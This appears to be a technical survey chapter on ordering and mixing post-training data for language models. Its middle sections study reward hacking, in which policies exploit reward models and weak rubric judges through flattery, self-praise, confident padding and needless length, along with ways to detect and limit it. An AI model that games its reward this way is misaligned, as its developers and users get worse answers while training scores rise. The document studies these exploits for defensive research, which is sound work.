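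Yang and colleagues also trained some domains together. After training on instruction following, they ran a joint stage of about 70 steps, with 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. These tasks have similar response lengths and take a similar amount of time to check. Scores did not fall on any benchmark. But adding other domains to a later long-document stage harmed unrelated abilities, so they used only long-document tasks in that stage.

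The effect of a domain's share varies between recipes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) limits multiple-choice questions to 9% of one mixture and 4% of another, because too many of them harmed instruction following. Yang and colleagues used 55% multiple-choice questions without seeing this problem, perhaps because their stage was short and included structured output.

### All domains together

When a model trains on several domains at once, each domain's share of the batch should be set explicitly, because the sizes of the prompt pools are a poor guide to how much training each domain needs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists about 350,000 tasks before filtering, of which only about 1,700 involve multi-step tool use. Uniform sampling would put fewer than one of these in an average batch of 128. The team instead gave each domain a fixed share. Within each domain, they sampled tasks according to a bell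 curve over success rates, which shifted from easy to hard tasks during training. Whenever progress stalled, they measured the success rates again and built a new curriculum.

A comparison at identical domain shares found that random sampling favoured easy tasks and left the harder ones unlearned, while the curriculum gave stable progress. This supports the difficulty schedule but doesn't test joint training against sequential training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, calls joint training more stable and better overall than Nvidia's earlier staged approach. Its evidence is that scores on many benchmarks rose together during one joint run, which doesn't show how a staged run on the same data would have done.

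*Nemotron 3 Nano* also reports that training on a single environment often permanently reduced performance elsewhere, while Wang and colleagues saw few lasting losses. The two findings may be compatible, because a single environment can be as narrow as producing data in a required format, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on broad domains in an order chosen to repair earlier damage.

One indirect comparison favours the sequential recipe. Yang and colleagues started from the same pretrained model as *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and their model scored higher on nearly every benchmark, including 87.2% against 68.3% on LiveCodeBench and 82.9% against 71.5% on IFBench, another test of instruction following. But they also used different fine-tuning data and added a distillation stage, so the schedule may account for little of the difference.

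*Olmo 3* tests mixing more cleanly by comparing single-domain runs with a run on a mixture of domains. Training only on instruction following raised the IFEval score but lowered chat quality on AlpacaEval. The mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept chat quality high. Single-domain runs had higher training rewards than the mixture but did no better on benchmarks, so a lower training reward in a joint run isn't proof of harmful interference. The experiment didn't include a run that trained on the same domains in sequence.

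The Olmo team tested whether preference training, in this case DPO, should come before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9% when reinforcement learning directly followed supervised fine-tuning and 74.1% with DPO in between. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison measures the effect of adding DPO, not of doing it before reinforcement learning.

Other developers combine the two approaches. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai describes joint training on four reasoning domains, followed by separate stages for agent tasks and general conversation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) mixes reasoning, code, agent and general tasks in every stage but shifts the proportions over time. The table summarizes the main recipes:

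| Report | Order after supervised fine-tuning | Mixture | Difficulty filter | Evidence for the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF, instructions, mathematics, code, software | One domain per stage | Drops mathematics problems a 7B model solves at least 75% of the time | One reversed order, without figures |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions, joint stage, distillation, RLHF, long documents, code, software | 55/30/15 in the joint stage | Drops code problems a 120B model solves in 8 of 8 attempts | Observed losses and recoveries |
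| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Joint RLVR, RLHF, joint RLVR again | Fixed domain shares | Drops tasks the model always solves | Difficulty curriculum against random sampling |
| *Olmo 3* | DPO, joint reinforcement learning | Mathematics 29%, instructions 29%, code 22%, chat 20% | Drops prompts the 7B model solves more than 62.5% of the time | Mixture against single domains |
| *GLM-5* | Reasoning, agents, general, distillation | Mathematics, science, code and tool-based reasoning about equal | Keeps problems the previous model rarely solves but stronger models can | Gains in each domain, no comparison |
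| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Several joint stages | More reasoning and general tasks early, more code and agent tasks later | Difficulty changes by stage | Recipe and reasons, no comparison |

NVIDIA's later models moved further towards joint training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines RLVR and RLHF in a single stage, in which the training system sends each response to the verifier or reward model for its domain. After this stage, the resulting model serves as the starting point for specialist teachers.

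### Rehearsal

Rehearsal means continuing to sample data from earlier training so that the model doesn't forget what it learned. Joint training rehearses every domain automatically, but a sequential schedule has to add rehearsal.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT. OpenAI found in 2022 that RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. It countered this by adding next-token prediction on pretraining text to the objective:

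$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{RLHF}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward minus the usual drift penalty. The second rewards the model for assigning high probability to ordinary text, and $\gamma$ controls its weight. For each mini-batch, the training program added the gradients of the two terms. This reduced the performance drops on all the affected benchmarks, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some. Raising the drift penalty to 100 times its default value did not fix the problem, probably because the penalty only limits changes in responses to RLHF prompts, while the pretraining term directly protects predictions on other text.

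Wang and colleagues use a small amount of rehearsal within mathematics. After each epoch, their filter removes problems that the model always or never solved. It then returns each always-solved problem with a 1% chance, in case the model forgets it, and each never-solved problem with a 10% chance, in case the model has since learned to solve it. If the model always solves 4,000 of 10,000 problems and never solves 1,000, the next epoch contains the other 5,000 plus about 40 always-solved and 100 never-solved problems.

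Recent recipes also recover lost skills by *on-policy distillation*. The current model, the student, writes a response to a prompt from an earlier domain. A teacher, usually an earlier checkpoint that was strong in that domain, then evaluates every token. In Yang and colleagues' version, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t|s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the response so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the advantage is +0.69, and the update makes that token more likely. Unlike GRPO, distillation gives a signal at every token where student and teacher differ, whatever reward the response earns. It also needs no group for comparison, so *GLM-5* uses only one response per prompt in this stage.

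For mathematics, Yang and colleagues used the model from before any reinforcement learning as the teacher. Distillation raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. On difficult chat prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5% to 85.5% in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7% after 160. The chat comparison doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher, which had itself gone through RLHF. Distillation saves computation when suitable checkpoints already exist, but saves less when developers have to train the teachers first.

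### Choosing shares with small runs

Instead of guessing the domain shares, developers can estimate them from *proxy runs*, which train a small model, or train for a short time, on different mixtures. They fit a formula that predicts performance from the shares, then use the mixture with the best prediction. Xu and colleagues describe several such formulas. The simplest is linear, but the maximum of a linear formula always puts all the training into one domain unless the search excludes such extremes. MoDoMoDo, a method for RLVR, uses a quadratic formula, which can represent interactions between domains. Suppose the predicted average accuracy is

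$$50 + 12w - 15w^2$$

where $w$ is the share of mathematics in a mixture of two domains. Training on mathematics alone would give 47%, and leaving it out would give 50%. The best share is 40%, with a predicted accuracy of 52.4%.

Choosing a mixture takes more training runs when there are more domains. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for mixing pretraining data, uses roughly $c(m+1)$ proxy runs to recompute the shares of $m$ domains, with $c$ from 1 to 3. For six domains, that is 7 to 21 runs. In reinforcement learning, each run also has to generate rollouts, so a full search takes a lot of compute.

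The Olmo team therefore used a procedure that needed less compute. It trained an intermediate 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset at a time, tracked benchmark scores for the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and gave more weight to the datasets that seemed most useful. It also periodically trained on the whole mixture to check that training remained stable.

One supervised fine-tuning study started with 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding instruction-following examples raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4% but lowered a coding score from 35.4% to 25.0%. Such tests reveal conflicts between the added category and the base mixture, but they can't show how two added categories affect each other.

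The best mixture of domains may change with model size or training length. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining. Xu and colleagues report that in RegMix the ranking of mixtures stayed stable across the model sizes tested, while AutoScale found that the best mixture changes with the amount of training data. In post-training too, developers often assume that results transfer between model sizes. *Olmo 3* reused the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement-learning mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model to save time and computation, so it doesn't show whether that mixture was also the best for the larger model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) likewise bases its comparisons of reinforcement-learning techniques on a smaller experimental model.

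AutoMixAlign, a preference-training method that Xu and colleagues also describe, adjusts the task mixture during training. It first trains a specialist model on each task, then gives more weight to the tasks where the general model's loss most exceeds the specialist's. This avoids assuming that one mixture stays best throughout, but requires an extra model for each task.

A longer run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model shows why fixed shares can become a problem. Between steps 750 and 2,300 of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025 and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench. The AlpacaEval chat score, which was 78.6% before reinforcement learning, fell from 74.2% to 69.1% over the same steps. Chat prompts made up about a fifth of the mixture, which evidently wasn't enough to preserve the original score. A larger share might have helped, but if the judge scoring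 the chat responses rewarded the wrong qualities, more chat training could have made the decline worse.

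## Scheduling when the reward model can be exploited

A flawed judge or reward model, one possible cause of the falling chat score in the Olmo run, can also make a useful prompt harmful as training continues. Once the policy starts producing responses that the reward model overrates, every further step on that prompt makes those responses more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

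Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model at first scores each of them correctly. Later, the policy learns to add a confident summary to its weakest response. The response is no better than before, but the reward model now gives it 0.8 instead of 0.4. GRPO turns these scores into the following advantages:

| True quality | Early score | Early advantage | Later score | Later advantage |
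|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.34 | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | +1.34 | 0.7 | +0.45 |

The update now pushes hardest towards the worst response. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive a general rule for an idealized small update of size $\eta$:

$$\text{change in quality} \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(Q, R)$$

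where $Q$ is the true quality of a response, $R$ is its reward, and the covariance is taken over the policy's responses to the prompt. In the example, the covariance falls from +0.0125 to −0.0025, so training on the prompt first raises quality and then lowers it. The variance of the rewards is 0.0125 both times, and the advantages have the same sizes. A sampler that chooses prompts by reward variance or absolute advantage would therefore keep choosing this one.

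When the reward comes from a judge that compares two responses, the covariance depends on how much the responses differ in quality and how reliably the judge picks the better one. If two responses differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time regardless of the size of the difference, taking the judge's pick instead of a random one raises expected quality by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. If the policy's responses become equally good, or the judge can no longer tell them apart, training on the prompt stops improving quality. If the judge is right only 45% of the time, its picks lower expected quality by 0.01.

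*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises its scores, but true quality improves only at first and then often declines. This pattern is known as *overoptimization*. For a schedule, it means that a prompt with a learned reward is useful only for a limited time.

### Choosing prompts that are harder to exploit

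*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) describes how researchers at ByteDance ran into this limit when they tried to improve RLHF by adding prompts. They started with one million prompts for mathematics, code, instruction following, creative writing and other tasks, then added five million more, mostly from open sources, and trained with PPO. The overall test score was 37.7, the same as their smaller model reached with the original million. Scores peaked around step 3,500 and then declined.

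Some tasks had a verifier. For the rest, a generative reward model compared the response with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, as chosen by a Bradley–Terry reward model.

About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the policy seemed to beat references that were supposed to be very good. Shen and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and exploited the reward model, often with particular patterns of wording. Exploitation was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

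Their remedy, Pre-PPO, selects the prompts with the lowest scores. The policy has more to learn from these prompts and has not yet found an easy way to exploit them. Because typical scores differ between domains, the method first normalizes them within each domain. It then keeps the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about half a million, and adds them to the original million.

Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training. They started with code alone, because unit tests are the hardest of their rewards to exploit, then gradually added mathematics before moving to the full mixture. Both the order and the prompt selection are static. They selected the prompts once, using a model of about 25 billion parameters, and reused the selection for one of about 150 billion.

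Human raters compared the larger model with one trained by ordinary PPO on the original prompts:

| Category | Ordinary PPO | New schedule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.3 | 66.1 | 0.41 |
| Science and mathematics | 76.7 | 80.6 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 46.7 | 48.3 | 0.39 |
| Creative writing | 52.1 | 54.6 | 0.09 |
| Code | 67.2 | 71.0 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 64.4 | 67.6 | 0.01 |

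The overall gain is fairly convincing, but the evidence for gains in individual categories is weak, even for science and mathematics, given the five separate tests. The raters also noticed more problems with how code was displayed.

Most of the gain came from selecting prompts. On a harder automatic test set, the larger model's score rose from 34.0 to 35.1 with Pre-PPO alone, and to 35.4 when code and mathematics prompts also came early in training. That change raised the science and code scores by just over a point each but lowered the score on unfamiliar tasks by 0.8.

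On the smaller model, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. Ordinary PPO then stopped improving, while the run with selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000, as would be expected if those prompts take longer to exploit. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% reduced performance, which is also consistent with this explanation. But Shen and colleagues report no run with a random 10% of the new prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from adding fewer prompts.

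Pre-PPO's rule of keeping low-scoring prompts also seems wrong for some tasks. Restoring the high-scoring mathematics and logic prompts it had removed improved performance slightly. When responses are scored against a known answer, a high score is more likely to mean that the policy has solved the problem. A low score is therefore a reason to keep a prompt mainly when the reward is easy to exploit.

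Shen and colleagues offer a second explanation for their results, based on how finely each reward distinguishes between responses. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, which is how much text must change to turn one into the other. Without a known answer, the generative reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses with very different wording. Verifiers, and to a lesser extent comparisons with known answers, also separated responses that looked alike. Shen and colleagues suggest that a policy that learns coarse differences first loses diversity and then has trouble learning fine ones. With their schedule, creative responses stayed more varied than under ordinary PPO. They did not directly test training on fine differences before coarse ones, partly because computing edit distances for every prompt takes too long.

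### When exploitation begins

How long a prompt stays useful depends on how its responses are rewarded. In the ByteDance runs, test scores on tasks judged against a sampled reference, or by the Bradley–Terry model, improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. Scores on tasks judged against a known answer improved until about step 2,800, and scores on tasks with a verifier improved for the whole run.

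Training starts with code and mathematics because of these differences. If all tasks start together, the most exploitable ones begin to decline while the others are still improving, and no single checkpoint is best for every task. If exploitation depends only on how long the policy has trained on a kind of task, adding creative writing at step 1,000 would move its peak from step 2,100 to around step 3,100, closer to the others. That assumption is optimistic, because a trick learned on one kind of task may carry over to another. The three rewards were also used for different tasks, so the tasks themselves may partly explain why some peaks came later.

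Exploitation can begin much sooner when a language model scores responses against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer graded the policy's answers on separate test questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

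Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a much stronger one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as one with 7 billion.

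| Reward | Independent measure peaks at | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled reference or Bradley–Terry model (Shen and colleagues) | Step 2,100 | Declines |
| Known answer (Shen and colleagues) | Step 2,800 | Stops improving |
| Verifier (Shen and colleagues) | No peak during the run | Still improving |
| Medical rubric, weak judge (Yang and colleagues) | Step 240 | Falls below its peak while the reward rises |
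| Science rubric, weak judge (Yang and colleagues) | Step 200 | Falls 21.5 points by step 600 |
| Medical rubric, weak judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Step 200 | Loses a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
| Medical rubric, strong judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | No peak during the run | Still improving |

Step counts are comparable only within a study, because models, batch sizes and learning rates differ between studies. Within each study, the more reliable reward lasted for more steps.

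The training reward can't be used to find the peak. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, whatever had happened to quality. An adaptive schedule needs some other measurement, and a panel of strong judges is expensive to consult regularly. They propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten responses to a question with the rubric in its prompt. A program then computes how probable each response is for the same policy with and without the rubric:

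$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

where the logarithms are averages per token. The result is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to answer unprompted in the way it does when it can read the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it as a signal for when to stop training. It could equally tell a curriculum when to move on, though they did not test this.

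### Changing the criteria during training

A schedule can change the reward criteria for a prompt that the policy has learned to exploit, instead of replacing the prompt. Motwani and colleagues do this in Rubric Curriculum RL. Their main experiment trains Qwen3-4B to write short fiction from the same 200 prompts throughout. The reward starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and gains another every 100 steps until there are thirteen. Plot comes next, then character, and originality comes last.

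The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With $k$ criteria in use, the weights are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \;\text{ for each earlier criterion } m$$

| Steps | Criteria in use | Weight of the newest | Weight of each earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 100–200 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 200–300 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
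| 400–500 | 5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 13 | 50% | 4.2% |

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. For each criterion, it compares the policy's eight stories for a prompt in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of the other seven it beats. The total reward is the weighted average of these shares across criteria. The method uses no stronger model or human labels, and relies instead on the starting model being better at recognizing a good story than at writing one.

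Suppose that in the fifth phase the policy learns a trick that raises a story's win share on the newest criterion from 50% to 90%. That criterion has a weight of 50%, so the trick adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the reward. In the sixth phase, the criterion's weight falls to 10%, and the trick adds 0.04. If the trick also lowers the story's win share on the criterion introduced in the sixth phase by 10 percentage points, it subtracts 0.05. The net change is then −0.01, so training discourages the trick.

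The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion improved throughout, but the overall quality of the stories peaked, on average, near step 100. The schedule is static because it applies this average to every criterion. They propose detecting each criterion's peak automatically in future work.

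Three annotators compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred those from the trained model over those from the starting model 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the whole method improves stories, but the annotators did not see stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, so their ratings don't measure the effect of the curriculum. The only evidence of that effect comes from comparisons by GPT-5.2. The table gives win rates against the starting model on two fiction benchmarks and an Elo rating, which starts at 1,000 and also reflects comparisons with other models.

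| Reward | FictionBench wins | Creative Writing wins | Creative Writing Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1,210 |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1,357 |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1,195 |
| Curriculum, pairwise, equal weights | 72.1% | 66.1% | 1,445 |
| Curriculum, pairwise, half weight on the newest | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1,577 |

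Pairwise judging raised the win rate on FictionBench more than the curriculum did, adding 12 points without the curriculum and 18 with it. The curriculum added 4.3 points when combined with pairwise judging and lowered the win rate by 1.8 points without it. A FictionBench evaluation uses 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so differences of this size could be chance. The curriculum's advantage is much clearer in the Elo ratings. The curriculum also kept the policy's output more varied. With the curriculum, the policy retained 93% of its initial entropy at the end of training, whereas it fell to 83% within 300 steps without it.

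The order of the criteria mattered little. Three random orders gave FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, as good as or better than the planned order. On the other benchmark their results ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, and the order with the lowest win rate had the highest Elo rating of all, which shows how noisy these measurements are. Adding the usual drift penalty, the standard protection against reward hacking, reduced the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, so in this setting it also prevented nearly all the improvement.

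The curriculum has clearer support on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics for grading the answers. Motwani and colleagues used thirteen general criteria and added one every 50 steps. They report these improvements over the starting model:

| Reward | All of HealthBench | Criteria that several doctors had validated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 8.3% | 7.5% |
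| Separate rubric for each question | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Curriculum, pairwise | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Here most of the gain comes from the curriculum, and pairwise judging adds little. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to how objectively a judge can apply the criteria. Checking whether an answer lists a drug's side effects is fairly objective, so absolute scores already work well, whereas the quality of a plot is easier to judge by comparison.

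Pairwise judging also requires many more judgments than absolute scoring. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on all thirteen criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt at each step, whereas absolute scoring with the whole rubric takes eight judgments. Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments to reduce the number of pairs.

Rubric Dropout changes the criteria at random instead of in sequence. At every step, it removes 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all rollouts in a group. Between steps 400 and 600, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge on medical questions was 30.1% with half the criteria removed and 28.2% with none removed. On science questions, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it.

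Dropout slows exploitation without stopping it, partly because of how GRPO normalizes rewards. Averaged over many random selections, removing criteria shrinks every response's lead over its group by the same factor, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. A trick that works on one criterion is therefore still rewarded on average, though its reward varies more from step to step. In Rubric Curriculum RL, by contrast, the average reward for such a trick falls permanently once the next criterion is added.

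Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's rollouts differ most. This is the rubric version of selecting by reward variance, and it averaged 27.0% on the medical questions, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. They suggest that responses often differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit. POW3R can keep the weight on such a criterion for as long as some responses exploit it and others don't. Rubric Curriculum RL also concentrates weight, giving half to one criterion, but it moves that weight after a fixed number of steps. No experiment has compared the two directly.

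### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The policy can exploit the reward model partly because its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Iterated RLHF addresses this by repeating RLHF in rounds, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses and training a new reward model each time.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and provided the measure of true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on its responses had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

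In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, eventually dropping below zero on the simulated raters' scale. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model stayed above zero even at that distance. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

Wolf and colleagues varied the preference data used to train each reward model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round this meant training on four times as many comparisons as in the first. Using only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still gave much better results than the first round, so comparisons of more recent responses helped even without more data. Averaging the old and new reward models did not beat using the latest one.

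They also varied where the policy started each round. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable. The four rounds then total 24,000 PPO steps, but the final policy is trained for only the last 6,000, and the earlier rounds affect it only through the preference data they produced. Continuing from the latest policy did worst. After the policy overoptimized again in the second round, its average true quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model was new. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds with the worst overoptimization did not recover.

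A likely reason is that long training had reduced the policy's entropy, and with it the variety of its responses. A better reward model can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces. Shen and colleagues observed a similar decline in variety at ByteDance and give it as a reason why iterated RLHF had not solved their problem. Retraining the reward model is therefore most useful before exploitation is established. After that, it may be necessary to return to an earlier policy.

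*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a schedule that updates the reward model at every step rather than in separate rounds. The policy generates a group of responses, the method uses them to update the reward model, and the updated reward model then scores responses for the policy's next update. This leaves the policy almost no time to shift toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

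### What remains exploitable

Pre-PPO removes prompts but does not change the reward. A prompt that scored low can become exploitable later, after the policy discovers a trick on another prompt. Scoring the prompts again during training would catch some of these cases, but Shen and colleagues scored each prompt only once.

A curriculum over criteria makes it harder to exploit a weakness in a single criterion. It protects much less against a weakness in the judge, since the same judge applies every criterion. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies exploit judges through flattery, self-praise and needless length, all of which could help a response on many criteria at once. Motwani and colleagues checked for some tricks of this kind. Their trained model repeated phrases less than the starting model, while training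 on a fixed rubric increased repetition. Annotators' preferences didn't depend on whether the trained model's stories were longer.

Even a perfect judge can reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the model they had trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

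About 90% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can satisfy most of such a rubric by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement on HealthBench, so the HealthBench gains from Rubric Curriculum RL need a check that doesn't use a rubric. The first three criteria in that experiment are factual correctness, avoiding harmful advice and not inventing details, but the weighting rule shifts weight away from them as training goes on. By the final phase, each has a weight of 4.2%, while clarity, the last criterion, has 50%.

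Retraining the reward model can correct mistakes that nobody anticipated, as long as the people comparing the responses notice them. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the raters' judgment defined quality, so the raters could not be wrong. Real raters may prefer a long, confident answer to a correct one, and the next reward model, trained on their labels, would then make the same mistake. The reward model also stays fixed for thousands of steps within each round, and in every round its scores diverged again from those of the simulated raters once the policy had moved far enough. Updating the reward model at every step eliminates these long intervals between updates. But if the updates rely on the policy's own responses without new human judgments, an error that the reward model makes consistently may persist.

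## Ordering preference pairs

The stored pairs in DPO stay the same throughout training, but their effect on the policy changes. With $d(y)$ again as the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model, the loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,[d(y_c) - d(y_r)]$$

where the margin $m$ measures how far training has separated the two responses. Differentiating gives

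$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, or $1/(1+e^m)$, is the pair's *gradient weight*. With $\beta = 0.1$, it changes as follows:

| $d(y_c) - d(y_r)$ | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
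| −40 | −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A correctly labelled pair normally moves down the table and loses nearly all its weight. A mislabelled pair moves up if the policy learns the right preference from other pairs. Suppose five pairs teach the same preference, but one has its labels swapped. At the start, each pair has a weight of 0.5, so the four correct pairs outweigh the swapped one. When the correct pairs reach a margin of 1.39, each has a weight of 0.2, while the swapped pair has a weight of 0.8. The correct pairs' weights now also total 0.8, so the two sides cancel out and learning stops. In practice, a large model can also memorize the wrong label, which lowers the pair's weight but leaves the policy with the error.

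The weight equals $1 - e^{-L}$, so DPO gives the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss. Even with uniform sampling, training therefore increasingly concentrates on the pairs the policy gets wrong, whether they are difficult or mislabelled.

The margin is relative to the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, including pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. If training replaces the reference model with the current policy, every margin returns to zero and every weight to 0.5.

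### What makes a pair hard

Most curricula for preference pairs go from easy to hard, but researchers define a hard pair in several ways. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the quality gap, which is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's, and counts pairs with a small gap as hard. The ratings come with the dataset, so this takes no extra computation, but it gives the same order for every model.

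Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss. They train a model on half of the pairs, compute the loss on the other half, and then swap the halves, so each pair's score comes only from models that haven't trained on it. They average the results over three random splits. The score depends on the model, and mislabelled pairs count as hard.

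Annotator disagreement is a third measure of a pair's difficulty. In an OpenAI summarization dataset, annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum-RLAIF* that a 70-billion-parameter model labelled the low-confidence pairs less accurately. A pair can also count as hard because its prompt is demanding, no matter how different the two responses are.

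These definitions can produce four different orders for the same pairs, as in this invented example:

| Pair | Rating gap | Loss | Annotators who agree | Prompt difficulty (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two good replies to a greeting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 55% | 1 |
| B: a valid proof and nonsense | 8 | 0.1 | 100% | 9 |
| C: a simple sum, labels swapped | 5 | 2.1 | 98% | 2 |
| D: a legal question, with a fluent wrong answer rejected | 7 | 1.3 | 80% | 8 |

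From easy to hard, the order is B, D, C, A by rating gap; B, A, D, C by loss; B, C, D, A by agreement; and A, C, D, B by prompt difficulty. Only the loss ordering puts the mislabelled pair (C) last, and prompt difficulty puts the clearest comparison (B) last.

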